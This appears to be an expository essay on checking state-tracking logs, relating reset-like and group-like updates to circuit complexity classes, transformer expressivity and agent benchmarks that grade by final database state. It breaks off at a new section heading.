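# Group-like and reset-like state updates in practical grading tasks

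## Records of changes and what it takes to check where they end

State tracking is the problem of working out what condition a system is in after a sequence of changes. It comes up whenever someone checks an answer against a log. For example, an agent reports that a customer's account now has a certain address, a planner announces who ends up in which room, or a student gives the final value of a variable in a short program. The grader has to decide whether the recorded changes lead to the claimed final state. Developers now give much of this grading to language models, so it matters which kinds of record these models can check.

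A *reset-like* update sets a field to a fixed value, whatever the field held before. At the opposite extreme, a *group-like* update rearranges the possible states without merging any two of them, so someone can always undo it. The name comes from algebra, where a group is a collection of operations in which every operation has an inverse. Typing a new address over an old one is reset-like, and swapping two people's rooms is group-like. The difference greatly affects how far one can divide the checking among many checkers working at once, though it looks slight in a log.

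### Five entries and a wrong answer

For example, a support ticket might have two fields, owner and backup, each holding either Ana or Ben. Both fields start as Ben, and the record has five entries.

| Entry | Owner afterwards | Backup afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Ben | Ben |
| 1. Set owner to Ana | Ana | Ben |
| 2. Swap owner and backup | Ben | Ana |
| 3. Set owner to Ben | Ben | Ana |
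| 4. Swap owner and backup | Ana | Ben |
| 5. Set backup to Ana | Ana | Ana |

Suppose the answer under review says that the ticket ends with Ben as owner and Ana as backup. A hurried grader without the two right-hand columns looks for the last entry that sets each field. Entry 3 sets the owner to Ben and entry 5 sets the backup to Ana, so the grader passes the answer. The answer is wrong because the ticket ends with Ana as owner. Entry 1 set the owner to Ana, entry 2 moved that value to the backup field, where entry 3 didn't overwrite it, and entry 4 moved it back.

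The *state* is everything about the tracked system that later changes or the final question can depend on. Here it is the pair of names, so there are four possible states. It does not include the ticket's timestamp, because no entry or question depends on the time. If an entry could say "undo the previous change", the state would also have to include what the previous entry had overwritten, because the effect of the undo would depend on it.

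An *update* is one entry of the record, treated as a function from the state before it to the state after it. Updates compose, meaning that applying one and then another is also a function on the same four states. Write (x, y) for a ticket with owner x and backup y. Entries 1 and 2 together turn (x, y) into (y, Ana). Entries 3 and 4 together turn (x, y) into (y, Ben). Composing these two functions gives (Ana, Ben), and entry 5 changes that to (Ana, Ana). The whole record is therefore a single function that gives (Ana, Ana) for every starting state. Two people could have worked out the two pairs of entries at the same time, because neither needed the other's result.

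The *update monoid* is the set of all functions that can be made by composing the allowed updates, including the identity function, which changes nothing. If the ticket system allows the swap and every way of setting a field to a name, the monoid contains 14 of the 256 possible functions on four states. These are the identity, the swap, eight functions that set one field to a name and fill the other with the old value of either field, and four that set both fields to names. Solving the *word problem* means finding the single function that a given sequence of updates composes to.

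This setup is standard. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) starts from a finite set of states and a rule q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), which turns the old state and the new entry into the new state. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) starts directly from the monoid, and its smallest example is a single light switch. A grader needs only the composed function's value at one known starting state, which is slightly less than the word problem provides. This difference hardly matters for a fixed state set, because checking all four starting states takes four times as much computation as checking one, however long the record is.

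Overwriting differs from swapping in that it merges states. "Set owner to Ana" turns both (Ana, Ben) and (Ben, Ben) into (Ana, Ben), and no later entry can separate them. The swap sends the four states to four different states, and a second swap puts them back. Some entries are neither reset-like nor group-like. For example, "copy the owner into the backup field" merges states, but what it writes depends on what was there before. Such entries are common in spreadsheets and cause more trouble than one would expect.

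An update monoid is *aperiodic* if repeating any element eventually has no further effect, meaning that for every x there is some n with xⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹. Without the swap, the ticket system's monoid has only nine functions, and repeating any of them has no further effect. With the swap, the monoid is not aperiodic, because repeated swaps alternate between two functions forever. The test must cover the whole monoid, not just the entries the system offers, because several updates that each settle when repeated can compose to one that cycles.

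### How much one can do at once

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a word problem by how fast it can be solved when many steps run in parallel. Their model is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each compute a simple function of true-or-false inputs and pass the result on. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, and it represents time because gates on the same level can work simultaneously. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about records of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. Four classes of such families matter here, and in all four the size may grow only polynomially with the length of the record.

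AC0 circuits have constant depth, meaning the same number of layers for ten entries as for ten million, and use AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs. Such circuits can find a last write. For each entry in parallel, a small group of gates checks that the entry sets the owner to Ana and that no later entry sets the owner, and one large OR gate combines the results. In a record of only swaps, however, the outcome depends on whether the number of swaps is even or odd, and theorists proved in the 1980s that no AC0 family can compute this.

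ACC0 is AC0 plus gates that test whether the number of true inputs is a multiple of a fixed number, such as 2 or 3. One such gate can check whether a run of swaps cancels out.

TC0 circuits have AND, OR and NOT gates together with threshold gates, which test whether at least k inputs are true. Threshold gates can take a majority vote, and a constant number of layers of them can add up a long column of numbers. They can also replace the modular gates. For example, a TC0 circuit can check whether a count is even by testing in parallel whether it is exactly 0, 2, 4 and so on.

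NC1 restricts gates to two inputs and lets the depth grow, but only with the logarithm of the length. The natural NC1 method for a record of changes is to compose the entries in pairs (entry 1 with entry 2, entry 3 with entry 4, and so on), then compose neighbouring results in the same way until one function is left. A thousand entries take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. Each round adds the same small depth, because a function on four states is a table with four rows, and composing two such tables takes the same work however long the record is. The word problem of *every* finite update monoid is therefore in NC1. AC0 is contained in ACC0, ACC0 in TC0, and TC0 in NC1.

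### The ceiling on a grader that answers at once

These classes are relevant to language models because most current models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text takes a weighted average of information from other positions, an operation called attention, and then processes the result on its own. The number of layers is fixed for a given model and does not increase with the length of the text.

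Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision computes only functions in TC0, and Merrill and colleagues start from this result. Logarithmic precision means that for a text of length n, the numbers inside the network have about log n bits, enough to write down a position in the text. In outline, the only operation in a layer that reaches across the whole text is essentially a sum of n short numbers, which threshold circuits can compute in constant depth. Stacking a fixed number of constant-depth layers keeps the total depth constant.

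So the bound covers a grader that reads the record and immediately answers "correct" or "incorrect". It doesn't extend to a model that first writes out intermediate states, because everything the model writes goes back into its input, and the number of sequential steps it performs grows with the length of its output.

TC0 is an upper bound, and a given transformer may well fall some way below it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows that how far below depends on technical choices about arithmetic. With a fixed number of bits per number, and under the paper's rounding rules, standard softmax attention handles exactly the word problems that correspond to constants, which are fields that an entry can write only once. Extra precision inside the attention step extends this range, but not to all aperiodic monoids. An idealised transformer with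 logarithmic precision, which attends equally to all the best-matching positions, handles the word problems of every monoid whose groups are all solvable (the next few paragraphs explain "solvable").

Changing the architecture helps only in some cases. Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions of state-space models such as Mamba lie within TC0, even though these models process text one position at a time and appear to carry a state along. But one variant of Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, can solve the word problem of any finite monoid. The ceiling therefore applies to particular designs, above all the transformer, and not to neural networks in general.

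### Three kinds of update monoid

For a fixed finite set of states, the difficulty of the word problem depends on the groups inside the update monoid. A group inside a monoid is a set of elements where composing any two gives an element of the set, and each can be undone by an element of the set. In the ticket system, "change nothing" and "swap" form a two-element group. A group is *solvable* if it can be built in finitely many layers from commutative groups, in effect from counters that wrap around. The smallest non-solvable group consists of the 60 even permutations of five items.

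- If the monoid is aperiodic, its word problem is in AC0.
- If all groups inside the monoid are solvable, its word problem is in ACC0.
- If the monoid contains a non-solvable group, its word problem is NC1-complete.

A problem is NC1-complete if it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 translates into it by a very simple rewriting. A constant-depth method for one NC1-complete problem would therefore give a constant-depth method for every problem in NC1.

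Barrington and Thérien worked out most of this correspondence in a 1988 paper that Liu and colleagues call a "Rosetta Stone" between circuit complexity and the algebra of monoids. Barrington, Compton, Straubing and Thérien made it exact for finite-state problems in 1992. The circuits for aperiodic and solvable monoids come from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks a finite-state system into overwritable memories (flip-flops) and simple groups. The completeness result for non-solvable groups is Barrington's theorem.

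Without the swap, the ticket system's monoid is aperiodic, and a grader is right to look up the last writes. With the swap, the only non-trivial group in the monoid has two elements, so the word problem is in ACC0 but no longer in AC0. If the ticket has five fields and an entry can swap any two of them, the swaps alone generate S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five items, and the word problem becomes NC1-complete. Four fields would not be enough for this. The wording of each entry stays the same, so a reader of the log might not notice the change.

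The assumption of a "fixed finite set of states" deserves some suspicion when applied to real systems. Liu and colleagues give explicit sizes for a transformer that tracks any solvable system in constant depth. The depth is constant only in that it does not depend on the length of the record. It grows a little faster than the square of the number of states, and the width includes a term that is doubly exponential in that number. These sizes are usable for four states. A database with hundreds of interacting fields has far too many states to list, so membership in ACC0 is little help by itself, and it is more useful to ask whether the database splits into small parts that can be tracked separately. If a record can create new rows without limit, the state set is infinite and the classification does not directly apply.

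### What is proved, and what rests on a conjecture

Every statement in the classification is a theorem. The boundary around AC0 is also a theorem, and its proof requires no unproven assumptions. A monoid that is not aperiodic contains a cycle, and tracking that cycle requires counting modulo some number, which AC0 cannot do.

The claim that non-solvable records lie beyond constant depth is weaker because it rests on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1. If the two classes were equal, constant-depth threshold circuits could compose permutations of five items. Liu and colleagues prove that a non-solvable system has no transformer solution of constant depth, polynomial width and logarithmic precision unless TC0 = NC1. Complexity theorists widely support the conjecture, but as Merrill and colleagues point out, nobody has shown unconditionally that any polynomial-time problem lies outside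 TC0. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) relies on a separation between constant and logarithmic depth for a hardness result. It describes this separation as widely believed but unproven, and lists composition in non-solvable groups among the natural candidates for establishing it.

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still an open question, but such statements can go out of date within weeks, since AI systems proved a string of famous conjectures in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of OpenAI's results as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, including proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and of the equality of logarithmic space with its randomised version. None of the titles concerns TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of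 P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes, whose circuits can do more than arithmetic. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, notes a similar limit in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). OpenAI's new lower bound on matrix multiplication holds for arithmetic circuits, and there is no proof for Boolean ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* still states TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption wherever it needs it.

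The lower bounds that theorists can prove for threshold circuits are close to those they would need to separate TC0 from NC1. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems with a verification date of 10 August 2026, reports that any threshold circuit of depth d that decides whether the number of true inputs is even needs at least about n^(1+c^(−d)) wires, or connections between gates, where n is the number of inputs and c is roughly 2.41. At depth 3 that is about n^1.07, barely more than one wire per input, and the excess shrinks quickly as the depth increases. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would prove TC0 ≠ NC1. Part of the difficulty is that threshold circuits can compute functions that, on standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. This rules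 out a large family of "natural" proofs, which work by finding an easily recognisable property that random functions have and functions with small circuits lack.

### Long records and single records

These classes all describe how the work grows as records get longer, so none of them applies to a single record. The ticket system has five kinds of entry, four that set a field and one that swaps. That makes only 3,125 possible records with five entries, and a network could store the right answer to each. Liu and colleagues mention such memorisation as a constant-depth solution for any given length. Its drawback is that the network has to be wider when there are more possible records, and at fifty entries there are close to 10³⁵.

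A record from a hard family can also be easy to check by luck. If the last five entries in a long history of room swaps directly assign all five rooms, the earlier swaps aren't needed to find the final assignment.

The theory also doesn't specify a length at which a particular model must fail. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can track any finite-state system over T entries with depth proportional to log T, using the same tournament that puts the word problem in NC1. A thousand entries need only ten rounds, so a model with many dozens of layers might in principle handle longer records than most graders ever see. But training may not find such a solution. In their experiments, transformers did learn shallow shortcuts, but these tended to break on sequences longer than any in the training data, a failure of length generalization. This happened even for systems that have a constant-depth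 solution.

If a model grades twenty room swaps correctly in a single pass, that doesn't refute the conjecture, and if it gets them wrong, the cause is probably something other than the limits of TC0. A test for the classes in a model's behaviour has to keep the kind of update fixed and measure how the error rate changes as the records get longer, preferably by doubling their length each time.

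## Edited database fields, where the last write decides

Customer-service work changes records mostly by overwriting them. When a customer moves house, someone types the new address over the old one, and the old address no longer matters. Language-model agents now do some of this work, talking to customers and calling software tools that change the company's database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, with another language model playing the customer. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with a goal state. The agent passes if the two are identical and its messages contained the necessary facts, such as the amount of a refund.

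### Grading by the final database

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) calls this final-state evaluation. A reference sequence of tool calls produces the goal state, and an agent may reach that state through any sequence of calls. The program that compares the states doesn't have to track updates, because each tool is a deterministic Python function and the database has already applied the calls in order. A grader that has only the log, as a language model reviewing a transcript often does, has to track the updates itself.

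Later benchmarks refine this comparison. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) runs agents on replicas of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. It copies the database tables before and after each run and computes which rows the agent added, deleted or changed. The agent fails the task if any change does not match a stated expectation, unless the change is in a field the task ignores, such as a timestamp. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) compares snapshots of five mock services in the same way, and on safety tasks it gives negative scores for harmful actions such as deleting protected emails.

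In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues require the whole final database to be identical to the goal database, so a stray edit to another customer's order would fail. Pysklo and colleagues therefore seem too harsh when they criticise τ-bench for checking only the target state and missing accidental changes elsewhere. The practical difference between Agent-Diff and τ-bench is that an Agent-Diff task writer describes the expected changes, while τ-bench derives a complete goal database from reference actions.

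Final-state grading misses mistakes that are later overwritten. An agent that enters a wrong address and then corrects it leaves the same database as one that got the address right the first time. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent can break the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. The goal state itself may also be wrong. According to Keren and colleagues, reviewers found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a corrected version has since fixed.

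### The seven write tools of a shop

The simulated shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database. The table classifies the effects of these seven tools, based on the shop's written policy and the published code.

| Tool | Main values it writes | Effect on order status | Effect on a gift-card balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| modify_user_address | Customer's default address | None | None |
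| modify_pending_order_address | Shipping address | Requires "pending", keeps it | None |
| modify_pending_order_payment | Payment method | Requires "pending", keeps it | Refund to the old card, charge to the new one |
| modify_pending_order_items | New items, payment method for the difference | "pending" to "pending (items modified)" | Price difference |
| cancel_pending_order | The status itself | "pending" to "cancelled" | Refund |
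| return_delivered_order_items | Items, refund method | "delivered" to "return requested" | None at this stage |
| exchange_delivered_order_items | Old and new items, payment method, price difference | "delivered" to "exchange requested" | None at this stage |

Yao and colleagues print the full code of the exchange tool, which shows how such an update works. The function first checks that the order exists and has the status "delivered", that the items belong to it, that the replacements are available variants of the same products, and that the payment method belongs to the customer. If a check fails, the function returns an error message and leaves the database unchanged. Otherwise it writes five fields.

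Four of the five values come from the agent's request or from the program text. The function calculates only the fifth, the price difference, which is still a fixed value for tracking purposes because none of the seven tools can change the prices it depends on. The function also sorts the item numbers before storing them, so two agents that list the same items in a different order produce the same record.

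The gift-card column is different because a refund adds to the existing balance, so a grader has to add up the amounts. The balance can also affect other columns, since an exchange paid by gift card goes through only if the card covers the price difference. A grader working from a list of attempted calls may therefore need the balance to know whether the status changed.

### The flip-flop

Setting an address to Oak Street and then to Elm Street has the same effect as setting it to Elm Street. For any two fixed-value writes x and y to the same field, x followed by y equals y. A field with two possible values and an additional "leave it alone" update is a *flip-flop*, the smallest memory that can be overwritten. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, write it as a monoid with three elements, 1, a and b, where x·a = a and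 x·b = b for every x, and composing with 1 changes nothing. Writing the same value twice is the same as writing it once, so the monoid is aperiodic. By the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, any other aperiodic system can be built from flip-flops alone.

A real address field has more than two possible values, but several flip-flops side by side can store it in binary. Ten are enough for 1,000 different addresses, and each new write sets all ten. The circuit doesn't need a list of possible addresses in advance, because it can treat each bit of the stored text as its own flip-flop. Each field can be tracked independently as long as no entry moves a value from one field to another. The swap in the support ticket broke that condition, so looking up the last writes gave the wrong owner.

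Pysklo and colleagues reduce every operation in their four services to inserting, updating or deleting a row. If "absent" counts as a possible value of a row, these operations are also fixed-value writes, as long as the new contents don't depend on the old ones. But an update needs the row to exist, which is a simple kind of guard.

### A circuit for the last write

The circuit sketched earlier looks for an entry that writes a value v to the field and that no later entry overwrites. Let W(i, v) be true if entry i writes v to the field, and let W(i) be true if entry i writes anything to it. Entry 0 stands for the starting value. After n entries, the condition for the field to hold v is

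H(v) = OR over i = 0, …, n of [ W(i, v) AND NOT W(i+1) AND … AND NOT W(n) ].

For example, a customer's default address starts as Ash Street, and the log has six entries.

| Entry | Writes to the default address | Any later write to it? | Bracket true for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. (start) | Ash Street | Yes | – |
| 1. Default address set to Oak Street | Oak Street | Yes | – |
| 2. Order 17 redirected to Pine Street | – | Yes | – |
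| 3. Default address set to Pine Street | Pine Street | Yes | – |
| 4. Default address set to Elm Street | Elm Street | No | Elm Street |
| 5. Order 23 redirected to Oak Street | – | No | – |
| 6. Order 31 cancelled | – | No | – |

Only entry 4 satisfies both conditions, so the default address is Elm Street. A grader who takes the last address in the log gets Oak Street, which belongs to an order, not the customer's profile. The circuit evaluates all seven rows in parallel.

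A circuit that computes the field's final value needs four layers of gates. The first negates each W(i), which is true when entry i writes to the field. The second computes "no later write" for each entry. The third combines this with W(i, v), which is true when entry i writes the value v, and the fourth is one large OR for each possible value. Reading the field and value from a fixed-format entry adds a constant number of layers, so the depth doesn't depend on the number of entries, as AC0 requires. With n entries and k possible values, there are roughly (k + 2)n gates, and the "no later write" gates have about n²/2 input wires in total. For 1,000 entries and ten values, that is about 12,000 gates and a little over half a million wires.

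A person or an ordinary program would use a simpler method, reading the log backward and stopping at the first write to the field.

### Statuses that only move forward

For guarded status changes, the first write decides instead of the last. Suppose the log for a pending order contains an attempt to cancel it, followed by an attempt to modify its items. The cancellation succeeds, the modification returns an error, and the order ends as "cancelled". If the modification comes first, the order ends as "pending (items modified)". The circuit is the same as before with "later" replaced by "earlier": the order ends as cancelled if some entry cancels it and no earlier entry has cancelled it or modified its items.

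The tool accepts changes to the shipping address only while the order is pending, so a grader can use the same check to determine which changes took effect. The grader then finds the last write among them. This adds a second circuit after the first, but the total depth is still constant.

Such statuses are always aperiodic because they can be arranged so that every tool either leaves an order where it is or moves it forward. Any composition f of tool calls then does the same. Starting from a status s, the sequence s, f(s), f(f(s)) and so on can only move forward until it stops, so it never cycles back to a status it has left. With m statuses, it stops after at most m − 1 moves, so fᵐ⁻¹ = fᵐ.

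One might think that the condition of never going back is stricter than necessary, because each guarded change by itself still settles when repeated. With two statuses that is true. If the shop had a tool for reopening cancelled orders, cancelling and reopening would simply form a flip-flop. With three statuses it can fail. Imagine a help desk with these rules:

1. If the ticket is open, put it on hold.
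2. If the ticket is closed, open it.
3. If the ticket is on hold, close it.

Applied in this order, the three rules close an open ticket and open a closed one. Each repetition switches the ticket again, so the grader has to know whether the number of repetitions was odd or even. "On hold" temporarily marks tickets that had one status while tickets with the other status are changed. With six statuses and a rule for every possible move, the rules can rearrange five of the statuses in all 120 ways, which puts the word problem in the hardest class.

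If the help desk records the status that resulted from each entry as well as the rule that someone applied, anyone can find the current status by reading only the last entry. Many ticket systems keep such a history, but a transcript of an agent's tool calls may contain only the attempted updates unless it also includes the replies.

### Reading the entries

Once every entry has the form "set this field to this value", finding a field's current value takes one line of code. Getting the entries into that form can be much harder. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, studied public issue trackers of Apache software projects. Every query about the logs can be answered from the field's value at creation or its latest update, so there are no updates to compose. Lee tested whether a model could recover the recorded value from the comments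 people wrote alongside the changes.

A typical comment is "moving this to the next release". It clearly describes a change, but the new value depends on which release comes next and how the project names it. Lee trained a four-billion-parameter model on 61,666 items from other projects and tested it on 500 free-form comments.

| Method | Correct values out of 500 comments |
|---|---|
| Adapted reader | 68.8% |
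| Frequency baseline from the training projects | 61.0% |
| Model trained on the creation line alone | 56.8% |
| Adapted reader without the comment | 51.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, reading the whole record | 9.6% |
| Hand-written parser | 4.6% |

The adapted reader beats the frequency baseline by 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.8 to 12.6. Its accuracy falls by 17.4 points without the comments, so it does use them, but most of its score seems to come from knowing which values these trackers usually contain. Lacking that knowledge probably also explains much of the poor result for GPT-6.1 Terra, a far more capable model that had no such training. Lee describes that comparison as exploratory, and the whole study is based on one training run.

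Some of these comments may not contain enough information to determine the value. When Lee tested 100 comments that state the change explicitly, the adapted reader got 92% right and the parser 85%. With a strict confidence threshold, the reader answered only 22 of the 500 free-form comments, all correctly.

Reading the evidence is also the problem when it is a series of screenshots. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with programs that inspect the application's data after an agent finishes. Human annotators judged 120 completed runs, and the paper compared two automatic graders with their verdicts. The coded check agreed with the annotators on 113 of the 120. A language-model judge, which read the agent's action trace and chose screenshots to examine, agreed on 95.

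The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, 97.3% against 92.2%. But a task has about seven items on average, and one wrong item can change the verdict on the whole task. Wei and colleagues give examples of what the judge missed. An agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell when they belong in adjacent cells, or edits a field in an only partly visible panel. The screenshots look almost right even though the stored data is wrong.

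The comparison somewhat favours code, because Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that a program can check. They excluded 17 that needed visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects two boxes. An automatic debugging procedure also raised the programs' agreement with the humans from 85.2% to 94.1% on the same 120 tasks. Before debugging, the programs were still better than the judge, but by a much smaller margin.

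### Why a trained transformer may still miss the last write

The last-write circuit is about as simple as circuits get, and a single attention head can in principle do the same job by attending to the most recent write. However, the best available theory of what transformers learn predicts that they do not learn this easily.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) develops this theory around C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting. At each position in a text, a C-RASP program can count how many positions so far have some property. It can add, subtract and compare the counts at that position, and combine the results with AND and NOT. It can also look a fixed distance back or use a repeating pattern of positions. The program's answer is its output at the last position.

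They prove that if a C-RASP program solves a task, an idealised training procedure eventually generalises to longer inputs. For a given length, the procedure chooses nearly the simplest transformer that perfectly fits all inputs up to half that length. Once the length is large enough, the chosen transformer is also correct on inputs of the full length.

They also prove that no C-RASP program recognises the strings over a, b and e in which b is the last symbol other than e. If a and b are two writes to a field and e is any entry about something else, recognising these strings means determining whether the field ends at b. C-RASP therefore cannot express the flip-flop.

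A program could try to find the last write by counting. A write at position i is the last one if the number of writes up to i equals the number in the whole log. The program can compute the first count at position i and the second at the end, but it can only compare counts that belong to the same position. Looking back a fixed distance helps if the last write is always within, say, five entries of the end, but not if it can be arbitrarily far back.

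A C-RASP program can check whether the first write was b. At each position, it tests whether the entry is a write of b and whether the number of writes so far is one. If both are true at any position, b came first. The AC0 circuits for the first-write and last-write questions are mirror images and equally easy, but only the first-write question is in C-RASP. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that C-RASP contains every *R-trivial* system, which is roughly one that can never return to a state it has left. The shop's order statuses are R-trivial.

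Listing a log with the newest entry first should therefore make it easier for a transformer to learn the task in a way that works for longer logs, since the last write then comes first. This prediction applies to models trained on reversed logs, but a model that has only seen logs in the usual order might well do worse on a reversed one.

C-RASP and AC0 overlap, but neither contains the other. C-RASP can decide whether a text has more a's than b's, which AC0 cannot, but it cannot express the flip-flop, which AC0 can. Circuit depth is therefore a poor guide to what a transformer will learn, even for very simple tasks. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer? (2025)* makes the same point about TC0 with a set of tasks that all lie in that class. Length generalization varies a lot across these tasks, depending on whether C-RASP can express them.

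The experiments so far agree well with the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols from 17 formal languages and tested them on strings of up to 150. The models generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on languages without one, including the last-write language. Yang and colleagues found a method for deciding whether a finite-state task has a C-RASP program, and tested 125 languages at lengths of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on tasks with a C-RASP program and fell quickly on tasks without one.

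These were small models trained from scratch on one task each, and Yang and colleagues removed the position information that most language models have. Models regularly fail in experiments on tasks outside C-RASP, but nobody has proved that they must fail under ordinary training. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression (2026)* calls C-RASP the most predictive account available, but reports that there is no general way to compute how long the training examples must be before a model generalises. Developers therefore can't work out how much training data is enough just from knowing that a task is in C-RASP, and they still have to measure large pretrained models' scores on reassigned variables directly.

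*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) distinguishes a checklist, whose items can be ticked but not unticked, from a rewritable register. It studies transformers with a fixed number of bits per number and no position information. Attention computes a weighted sum of values and divides it by the sum of the weights. A very small weight can be lost to rounding when added to a large sum of weights, yet still change the weighted sum of values. If the model ignores this effect, it has only checklist memory. Using the effect makes the flip-flop possible, but such rounding seems too fragile to rely on in a grader.

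Researchers noticed the practical problem before they had this theory. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of instructions to write a bit, read it back or ignore what followed. Across 10,625 models, they found a long tail of occasional wrong reads, both when the last write was far back and when writes came in quick succession. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

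One cause they discuss is dilution. If the right entry scores ten units higher than every other entry, softmax attention gives it about 22,000 times the weight of any other. That is over 99% of the total weight among 100 entries, but only about 18% among 100,000. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues scale up the scores with input length to prevent it, and the last-write task still falls outside C-RASP.

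The most effective remedy in the 2023 experiments was to also train on rare kinds of sequence, including long stretches with almost no writes. Even then, only 6 of 25 runs showed no errors. Tests of a grader on database logs are probably most revealing when the deciding write comes hundreds of entries before the end and is followed by many edits to other fields.

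## Switches, rotas and running balances, where updates count

Looking up the last write works when each log entry gives the new value. Entries such as "toggle the hall light", "the next person takes the duty phone" and "add 20 points" only describe a change to the old value, so a grader also needs the old value, which in turn depends on the one before it. For many such records, the grader can still find the current value quickly by counting the updates.

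### Counting that wraps around

A light switch has two states, and every press moves it from one to the other. Two presses cancel out, so the final state depends only on the starting state and on whether the number of presses is odd or even. Complexity theorists call this odd-or-even question *parity*. A duty rota works the same way with a longer cycle. Number the n people from 0 to n − 1 and suppose that person p starts. After advances of a₁, a₂, …, a_k places, the person on duty is

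p + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_k (mod n),

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The n possible advances form the *cyclic group* C_n, and the light switch is C₂.

The entries in a log of additions can be shuffled without changing the total. In a log of overwrites, the result depends on the order, and most entries don't affect it. A grader who misses one of a hundred address changes will probably still get the right answer, but a grader who misses one press of a switch will always get the wrong one.

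Parity is not in AC0 because it depends on every entry. We can start with a circuit that has two layers, an OR gate fed by AND gates. If an AND gate did not read some entry, changing that entry would change the parity but not the gate's output, so the gate would sometimes accept a wrong pattern. Each AND gate therefore has to read every entry, so it accepts exactly one pattern of presses. The circuit needs a separate AND gate for each of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns with an odd number of presses, or 524,288 gates for 20 entries.

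Extra layers help, but a constant number of them isn't enough. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed this in 1984 by fixing most of the inputs at random. A large AND gate then almost certainly receives a false input, and a large OR gate a true one, so both become constant. The surviving gates depend on so few free inputs that one can rewrite the circuit with one fewer layer. After a few rounds, the whole circuit depends on only a handful of inputs, although many are still free. Parity depends on every free input, so the circuit can't have computed it.

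A single modular gate from ACC0 is enough for the switch. For a rota of n people, the gate tests whether the number of true inputs is a multiple of n, and an entry that advances the rota by three places is wired to it three times. If there are n copies of the gate, each with a different number of extra always-true inputs from 0 to n − 1, exactly one copy outputs true, and which copy it is shows who is on duty.

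### Counting that stops at the ends

Suppose a support ticket has escalation levels 0 to 3. "Escalate" raises the level by one unless it is already 3, and "de-escalate" lowers it by one unless it is already 0. The entries look like advances of a rota, but the level stops at 0 and 3 instead of wrapping around. Three escalations in a row put the ticket at level 3, whatever happened before.

Clamped counters like this are aperiodic, for a reason that also applies to many other updates. When states are ordered from lowest to highest, an update is *order-preserving* if it never makes a lower state overtake a higher one, so that x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). Composing two such updates gives another, so any composition f of them is also order-preserving. For any state x, if f(x) ≥ x, applying f to both sides gives f(f(x)) ≥ f(x), and so on, so repeating f can only move the state up. If f(x) ≤ x, repeating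 f can only move it down. As with the shop's order statuses, this one-way movement has to stop, so no cycle is possible.

Unlike those statuses, a ticket's level may go up and down any number of times, provided the updates keep the levels in order. Escalating, de-escalating, "set to 2", "raise to at least 2" and "cap at 2" all keep them in order. Advancing the rota does not, because it sends the last person to the front while everyone else moves up.

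The problem is therefore in AC0 for any fixed number of levels, but looking up the last write isn't enough to solve it. Liu and colleagues found a neat method that a transformer can carry out in two attention layers, however many levels there are:

1. Ignore the limits and keep a running total of escalations minus de-escalations.
2. Go back from the end of the log until the totals have covered as many different values as there are levels.
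3. In that stretch, find the last time the total was at its highest and the last time it was at its lowest.
4. If the highest total came later, the ticket was at the top level at that moment. Otherwise it was at the bottom level when the total was lowest.
5. Add the remaining escalations and subtract the remaining de-escalations.

For example, a ticket starts at level 0 and goes through four escalations, one de-escalation, one escalation and two de-escalations. The running totals are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 2. Read backwards from the end, they cover four different values, 2, 3, 4 and 1. The highest, 4, last occurred after the sixth entry, so the ticket was at level 3 then. The two later de-escalations leave it at level 1, whereas the plain total is 2. If a log is too short to cover enough values, one can add imaginary de-escalations at the beginning, since they don't affect a ticket that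 starts at level 0.

### A balance that can't fall below zero

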